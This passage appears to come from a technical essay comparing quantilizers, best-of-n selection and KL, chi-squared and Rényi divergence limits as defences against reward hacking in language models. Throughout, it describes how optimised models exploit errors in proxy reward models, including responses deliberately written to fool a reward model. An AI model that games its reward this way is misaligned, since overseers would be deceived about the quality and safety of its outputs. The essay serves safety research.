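They then trained proxy reward models with 44 million parameters on the preferences of a larger reward model, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong. Each proxy scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When the true reward under best-of-n peaked and then fell, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached the same peak without the decline. When the proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best λ was zero, which is imitation.

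Khalaf and colleagues also prove that, under fairly general conditions, average true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. This makes the best n easy to find, but only with true rewards for a sample of responses. Their method for choosing λ also requires these rewards.

Huang and colleagues' pessimistic method is the threshold rule described earlier for an operator who knows U's root-mean-square error. Its density ratios are proportional to how far a score exceeds the threshold, and it corresponds to penalising chi-squared divergence. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead applies pessimism by penalising unusual responses. On GSM8K, the accuracy of this method kept improving as n grew, while that of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell.

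Softening the selection doesn't always help much. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection on models that control robots, with n = 75. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Well-chosen soft settings raised this by about 8 to 9 points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain. No single setting was best for both safe completion and safety violations under every type of scoring error, and the paper calls soft selection "a modest mitigation".

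Lowering n can work as well as softening the selection. In the six faulty combinations that Gui and colleagues found, capping n and softening the selection based on ranks each recovered 9.2 points of accuracy compared with best-of-32. The bound would suggest this, since both remedies reduce how far the agent can favour any one response.

### What the experiments measure

These experiments measure how much quality is lost when responses are selected using a flawed score. They don't test the limit on expected harm, because that limit is a theorem. The limit is also usually too loose to be informative about errors as common as the ones these experiments count. If a model gets 20% of problems wrong, the chance of a wrong answer under best-of-n is at most n × 20%, which reaches 100% at n = 5. In practice, accuracy often keeps improving well past n = 5, because most scores are better than the worst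 case that the limit allows for.

Rare catastrophes need a different kind of test. If one response in a million is catastrophic, the pool of about ten million responses that Khalaf and colleagues scored would contain around ten. Even if the gold reward model detected them, they would hardly change an average. At n = 100, the bound allows one catastrophe in every 10,000 returned responses, so seeing one could take a million draws.

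A test that finds no fault at small n does not show that a larger n is safe. Gui and colleagues prove that a fault in the top fraction δ of the ranking has almost no effect until n is around 1/δ. They conclude that no pool of responses can show that quality will keep rising once n exceeds the size of the pool.

Gao and colleagues note that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels, which supply the true score, and what people really want. They also didn't expect it to capture a model deliberately manipulating the score, because their models weren't capable enough. A more capable model might often write responses designed to fool the reward model. The bound would still hold, but k would be higher, and the operator would have to examine the model's ordinary responses to find that out.

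### Training a model on the selected responses

Best-of-n takes n times as much compute to generate each response. One way to avoid this is to fine-tune the language model to imitate what best-of-n would return, so that one draw is enough (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2025, *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*). Carey's game-playing networks used an earlier version of this shortcut, learning from the top fraction of human demonstrations.

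As with those networks, training doesn't guarantee a limit on the density ratios, because the fine-tuned model generates its own responses instead of returning one of N draws from γ. Suppose γ produces a harmful response once in a billion samples. Best-of-10 then returns it at most once in 100 million. If the fine-tuned model produces it once in 10,000 samples, the density ratio is 100,000, but the average training loss rises by only about 0.0001 nats.

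An operator can restore a limit by checking each response against γ, much like the clipping used by Prinster and colleagues. The operator chooses a threshold C and, for each response from the fine-tuned model, computes r, its probability under that model divided by its probability under γ. If r is at most C, the operator accepts the response. Otherwise, the operator accepts it with probability C/r, and after a rejection returns a fresh draw from γ. Accepted responses contribute at most C × γ(a) to the probability of any response a, and the fresh draws contribute at most γ(a), so the density ratio never exceeds C + 1.

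This check may reject nearly every response. Small changes in token probabilities multiply over a long text. If each of 500 tokens becomes 2% more likely, the whole response becomes about 20,000 times more likely. With C = 10, the operator would accept such a response about once in 2,000 attempts and otherwise return samples from γ.

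## How limits based on average divergence compare

Developers who train a language model on a reward usually penalise its average departure from the starting model instead of capping the density ratio of each response. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train the model to earn a high score from a reward model, minus λ times the KL divergence from the starting model. The starting model serves as γ, and the developer chooses λ. Because the penalty applies to the average, a few responses can become far more likely than under γ as long as the rest change little.

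### Two averages and a maximum

For an agent that takes action a with probability P(a),

- KL divergence = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a)/γ(a));
- chi-squared divergence = Σ P(a) × (P(a)/γ(a) − 1).

KL divergence and chi-squared divergence are both averages over the actions the agent takes, and both are zero when it samples from γ unchanged. Chi-squared divergence gives more weight to high density ratios. An action with a ratio of 1,000 enters the KL average as 6.9 and the chi-squared average as 999. Some papers halve the chi-squared figure.

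If the top fraction q contains only whole actions, every action a quantilizer can take has a density ratio of exactly 1/q. The quantilizer's KL divergence is then ln(1/q) and its chi-squared divergence is 1/q − 1, which are the highest values possible under the density-ratio cap. For q = 0.01, the matching limits are therefore ln 100 (about 4.6 nats) for KL and 99 for chi-squared, but an agent can stay within either limit and still exceed the cap.

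Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use a family of measures that contains all three limits. The Rényi divergence of order α is

(1/(α − 1)) × ln Σ P(a) × (P(a)/γ(a))^(α−1).

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, equals the logarithm of 1 plus the chi-squared divergence at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the highest density ratio as α goes to infinity. It never falls as α rises, so the same limit is at least as strict at a higher order.

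### A one-in-a-million catastrophe

Suppose γ causes a catastrophe with probability p = 0.000001, and let P be the agent's probability of causing it. Under a limit on average divergence, P is highest when the agent behaves like γ in every other respect. The three limits that match q = 0.01 then allow the following values of P.

- **Density ratio of at most 100.** P is at most 100 × 0.000001 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.
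- **Chi-squared divergence of at most 99.** The agent's divergence is (P − p)²/(p(1 − p)). Setting this to 99 gives P = p + √(99 × p(1 − p)) ≈ 0.00995, or about 1%.
- **KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats.** The agent's divergence is P × ln(P/p) + (1 − P) × ln((1 − P)/(1 − p)). At P = 0.381, the first term is 0.381 × ln(381,000) = 4.896 and the second is about 0.619 × ln(0.619) = −0.297. They add up to 4.60, so P can be about 38%.

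Making the base distribution γ safer helps much less under a KL limit. If one in a billion actions drawn from γ caused the catastrophe, the maximum probability of catastrophe under the density-ratio limit would fall a thousandfold, to 0.00001%. It would fall to about 0.03% under the chi-squared limit, but only to about 25% under the KL limit.

### What the operator has to assume about the cost

To turn a cap on the density ratio into a limit on harm, the operator needs only a finite average cost under γ, as in the original proof. The chi-squared limit also needs a finite variance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

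expected cost ≤ average cost under γ + (standard deviation of cost under γ) × √(chi-squared divergence).

For KL, the operator needs the cost to have thin tails, so that very large costs become rare at least exponentially fast. The limit is

expected cost ≤ (KL divergence + ln E_γ[e^(tc)])/t

for any positive t, and it is useless if E_γ[e^(tc)] is infinite for every t.

In the trading example, the hidden cost averages 0.945 under γ and has a standard deviation of 15.8. With budgets that match q = 0.1, the expected hidden cost can reach 9.45 under the density-ratio limit, 48.4 under the chi-squared limit and about 216 under the KL limit. The KL figure is the largest even though the operator has to know the most to calculate it.

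With heavier tails, limits on average divergence can give no protection. Suppose hidden costs start at 1, and the probability under γ of a cost above t is t^(−1.5). The average cost is 3, but the variance is infinite. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an expected cost of at most 300. Another agent might behave like γ except that, about ten times in a million, it picks an action with a cost above 100 million. γ picks such an action once in a trillion times. The agent's chi-squared divergence is 99 and its KL divergence is only 0.00015 nats, but its expected cost is about 3,000. By picking actions further into the tail, it could raise its expected cost without limit while keeping the same chi-squared divergence.

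Between these cases, a limit on the Rényi divergence of order α needs a finite average of c^(α/(α−1)), by Hölder's inequality. This exponent is 2 for chi-squared divergence, falls towards 1 as α rises, and grows without bound as α approaches 1, the order of KL divergence.

The chi-squared argument's one advantage is that it allows c to be negative. This advantage extends to quantilizers, because their chi-squared divergence is at most 1/q − 1. Suppose the score can miss benefits as well as harms, and the operator knows that the net error averages at most k with a standard deviation of at most s. A quantilizer's expected net error is then at most k + s × √(1/q − 1). Without a limit on s, only imitation had a guarantee in that setting.

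### When errors in the reward have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies this weakness of KL to RLHF, treating the reward as the sum of true utility and an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential in t. The paper proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, then for any target average reward, some policy reaches it with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy very occasionally produces responses with extremely high rewards. If true utility has light tails, its average ends up no higher than under the base model, so all the extra reward comes from error.

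With light tails, a bounded KL divergence does limit the average reward. If the error is also independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, the best policy's true utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues give an example of how this can fail without independence. True utility has a standard normal distribution, and the error has a variance of 4 when true utility is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of true utility, but among responses with a very high reward, average true utility returns to zero because nearly all of them are ordinary responses with a large error.

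A quantilizer keeps only responses above a threshold, so the example applies to quantilizers as well. Kwa and colleagues also prove that when the error is independent but has a sufficiently heavier tail, average true utility returns to its base level as the threshold rises, much like the earlier result for best-of-n. Capping the density ratio therefore limits the harm but can't make a heavy-tailed score informative.

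Researchers tested whether real reward models have heavy tails, using a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium one, Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens. Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from Llama, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. Since this gain is small for such a large divergence, they found no sign of the catastrophic case in these models, though they couldn't search every sequence.

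A light-tailed or bounded reward prevents the problem, so a developer could clip the reward. Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can create another problem. Financial returns, for example, have heavy tails, so a stock-trading agent with a clipped reward has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

Zhang and colleagues extend this work by showing that a limit on Rényi divergence of any order above 1 keeps the average reward finite for a class of heavy tails. The class includes tails that fall as e^(−√t), but not power laws such as the one in the earlier example. The best policy under such a limit gives each response a density ratio proportional to

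(U − t)^(1/(α−1))

if its score is above a threshold t, and zero otherwise. At α = 2 this is the rule given earlier for an operator who knows U's root-mean-square error. As α grows, the exponent approaches zero and the ratio becomes the same for every response above the threshold, which makes the policy a quantilizer.

In the researchers' experiments, higher-order limits reduced the growth of extreme rewards and kept the proxy in closer agreement with a trusted "gold" reward than KL did. Common open-source reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so the researchers made the tails heavy themselves for one set of tests. In another set, attacks that exploited the reward model's weaknesses produced the heavy tails. These results support the theory's account of what happens when tails are heavy, but they don't show how often developers face such tails.

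### The reply in favour of KL

An agent that uses its whole KL budget on a catastrophe is a worst case, and an agent trained to score highly has no particular reason to behave that way. The exact optimum of a KL-penalised objective has a simple form. Its density ratio is

e^(U/λ)/Z,

where Z is the average of e^(U/λ) under γ. If U lies between 0 and 1, Z is at least 1, so the ratio is at most e^(1/λ). At λ = 0.2 this is about 148, and the original proof then limits expected harm to 148 times the base level. The one-in-a-million catastrophe would have a probability of at most 0.015%, close to the quantilizer's 0.01%.

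The ratio is often lower still. For example, if scores are uniform under γ, Z is about 29.5 at λ = 0.2 and the highest ratio is about 5. The operator can check this by estimating Z as the average of e^(U/λ) over samples from γ.

But the limit loosens very quickly as λ falls, with e^(1/λ) reaching about 485 million at λ = 0.05. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) compare this with the optimum when developers penalise chi-squared and KL divergence together. The highest ratio is then about 1 + 1/λ, up to a constant factor, so lowering λ from 0.2 to 0.05 raises it from roughly 6 to roughly 21. They argue that the usual KL penalty is too weak to stop a model from exploiting errors in its reward.

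The reply also holds only if the range of U is small compared with λ. In the trading example, the crash scores 100. An agent at the exact optimum for λ = 20 has a KL divergence of only 0.40 nats, compared with 1.96 for the 0.1-quantilizer. Yet the agent's average true utility is −36.9, and it sets off a crash 10.3% of the time, compared with 1% for the quantilizer. The agent's chi-squared divergence is 10.5, so a chi-squared limit of 9, which matches q = 0.1, would have ruled it out.

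A trained policy may also fall short of the optimum. For any policy, the shortfall in the penalised objective equals λ times its KL divergence from the optimal policy, so a policy with a small shortfall can still make a rare catastrophe much more likely, just as it can under a small KL budget. Suppose λ is 0.2 and the optimal policy causes the catastrophe 0.015% of the time. A policy whose penalised score is only 0.01 lower could cause it about 1.4% of the time. A developer watching the training curve would probably think the two policies were equally good. Developers also often adjust λ during training to keep the KL divergence near a target, so e^(1/λ) isn't fixed in advance.

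The reply therefore holds for a bounded score, a fairly large λ and a policy very close to the optimum. Even then, the protection is relative to γ. The silent-teacher agents of Cohen and colleagues, for example, exploited behaviour to which the base model had assigned too high a probability.

### Why a log-probability bonus is different

The agents that Carey criticised for adding imitation to optimisation lack even this defence. They take the single action with the highest value of U + λ ln γ(a), where the second part is a bonus for actions that γ makes likely. The KL-penalised objective contains the same bonus and one more term:

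E[U] − λ × KL = E[U + λ ln γ(a)] + λ × (entropy of P).

Entropy measures how widely the agent spreads its probability across actions, so an entropy term in its objective rewards randomising. Without that term, the agent picks one action, or chooses arbitrarily between actions that tie.

In the trading example, a bonus agent with λ above about 16.8 always buys the index fund, and just below that value it always sets off a crash. The optimal KL-penalised agent isn't safe either, but its crash rate rises gradually as λ falls, from 10.3% at λ = 20 to 27% at λ = 16.

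Carey showed that the bonus agent's possible loss is unlimited when actions vary continuously. This result doesn't apply to the optimum of a KL-penalised objective, because a policy that always took one action of zero probability under γ would have infinite KL divergence, so the penalty rules it out.

### Penalising chi-squared divergence instead

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose replacing the KL penalty with one based on chi-squared divergence. Instead of an upper limit on hidden cost, they assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation r above zero over the situations and actions that a base policy produces. They prove that

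gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence)),

where each gain is the improvement over the base policy, divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If the right-hand side is positive, the agent has certainly improved on the base policy.

The theorem also covers quantilizers. With uniform scores and r = 0.9, it guarantees an improvement over imitation for any q between about 0.07 and 0.93. The largest guaranteed improvement is 0.61 standard deviations, at q = 0.28.

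The divergence in the theorem compares how often the agent and the base policy reach each situation and take each action there, much like the visit ratios in Kosoy's work. RLHF normally compares only the probabilities of actions in each situation. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one response to a prompt. But over a longer task, small changes in action can lead to very different situations. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, for example, slightly smaller doses of insulin led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for nearly any measure of divergence, penalising differences in action probabilities alone can't guarantee an improvement.

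The experiments tested penalties in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and glucose control, in RLHF, and in a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using each method's best penalty weight. In RLHF, a larger reward model supplied the "true" reward.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, visits | Chi-squared, visits |
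|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

In the table, "visits" means situations and actions counted together. In glucose control and the pandemic task, comparing visits instead of actions made a larger difference than using chi-squared instead of KL. Chi-squared had a large advantage over KL only in the tomato grid. In RLHF its advantage was 0.13, smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. When the researchers counted situations alone, KL did slightly better than chi-squared in the pandemic task. They also found chi-squared less sensitive to the penalty weight. This matters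 because the table's results use the weight that gave the best true reward, and an operator can't use the true reward to choose a weight.

The assumption about correlation is a serious weakness when operators are worried about a rare disaster. In the trading example, the correlation between proxy and true utility under γ is −0.39, so the theorem doesn't apply. Without the crash, the correlation would be 0.97. An operator who reviewed 500 trades and saw no crash would probably conclude that the proxy was excellent.

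Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, call the worst-case guarantee of this method weak. They train an agent against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Writing G for the gain in proxy reward in standard deviations, they show that the worst-case gain in true reward is

r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(chi-squared divergence − G²).

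For the quantilizer with q = 0.28, this raises the guarantee from 0.61 to 0.68. But both formulas are positive exactly when G is greater than √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence), so the newer one doesn't certify any additional policy as an improvement. It does give a better estimate of the gain and a better objective to train on. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than the earlier method across their environments, and more stable results when the correlation varied.

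### What each limit costs in usefulness

The matched budgets allow very different levels of risk but make little difference to the best achievable score. The table is calculated for uniform scores between 0 and 1, and its last column for a catastrophe that consists of the top-scoring millionth of γ.

| Limit | Best average score | Highest density ratio at that optimum | Most catastrophe risk the limit allows | Catastrophe risk at that optimum |
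|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio of 100 | 0.9950 | 100 | 0.01% | 0.010% |
| Chi-squared of 99 | 0.9956 | 150 | 1% | 0.015% |
| KL of 4.6 nats | 0.9963 | 272 | 38% | 0.027% |

An operator who wanted a chi-squared or KL limit to guarantee the quantilizer's 0.01% bound by itself would have to cut the chi-squared budget from 99 to 0.0098, or the KL budget from 4.6 nats to 0.00036. The best average score would then be 0.529 under the chi-squared limit and 0.508 under the KL limit, barely above the imitator's 0.5.

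The density-ratio cap has a different drawback, because a quantilizer needs at least 1/q draws from γ for each decision. A model trained with a KL penalty needs only one draw, and training can find good responses that would take billions of draws from γ to find. These advantages probably explain much of the KL penalty's popularity.

### Measuring the limits during training

KL divergence is the easiest of the three to measure for a language model. The developer draws responses from the model in training, computes the logarithm of each response's density ratio from the two models' token probabilities, and averages the results. In principle, the developer can estimate chi-squared divergence from the same samples, but a few responses with huge ratios can dominate the average.

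Suppose an agent behaves like γ, except that once in 10,000 responses it does something γ does once in a billion. That response has a density ratio of 100,000 and raises the chi-squared divergence to 10. A batch of 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of missing it, in which case the chi-squared estimate is close to zero. The KL estimate is hardly wrong even then, because the true KL divergence is only about 0.001 nats. KL is easier to measure partly because it gives so little weight to the rare events that worry the operator.

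Neither divergence has a simple formula when the agent's actions affect which situations it encounters. Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator network to distinguish the agent's situations and actions from the base policy's, and use its output to estimate the ratios. This estimate will be least reliable for situations the base policy rarely reaches, because the discriminator has few examples of them.

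No number of samples can confirm that a cap on the highest density ratio holds, because an action that breaks it may never be sampled. A quantilizer that draws its candidates from γ needs no such test. Developers who instead train a model can measure its average divergence throughout training, but they can enforce the cap only by checking each response, as described earlier.
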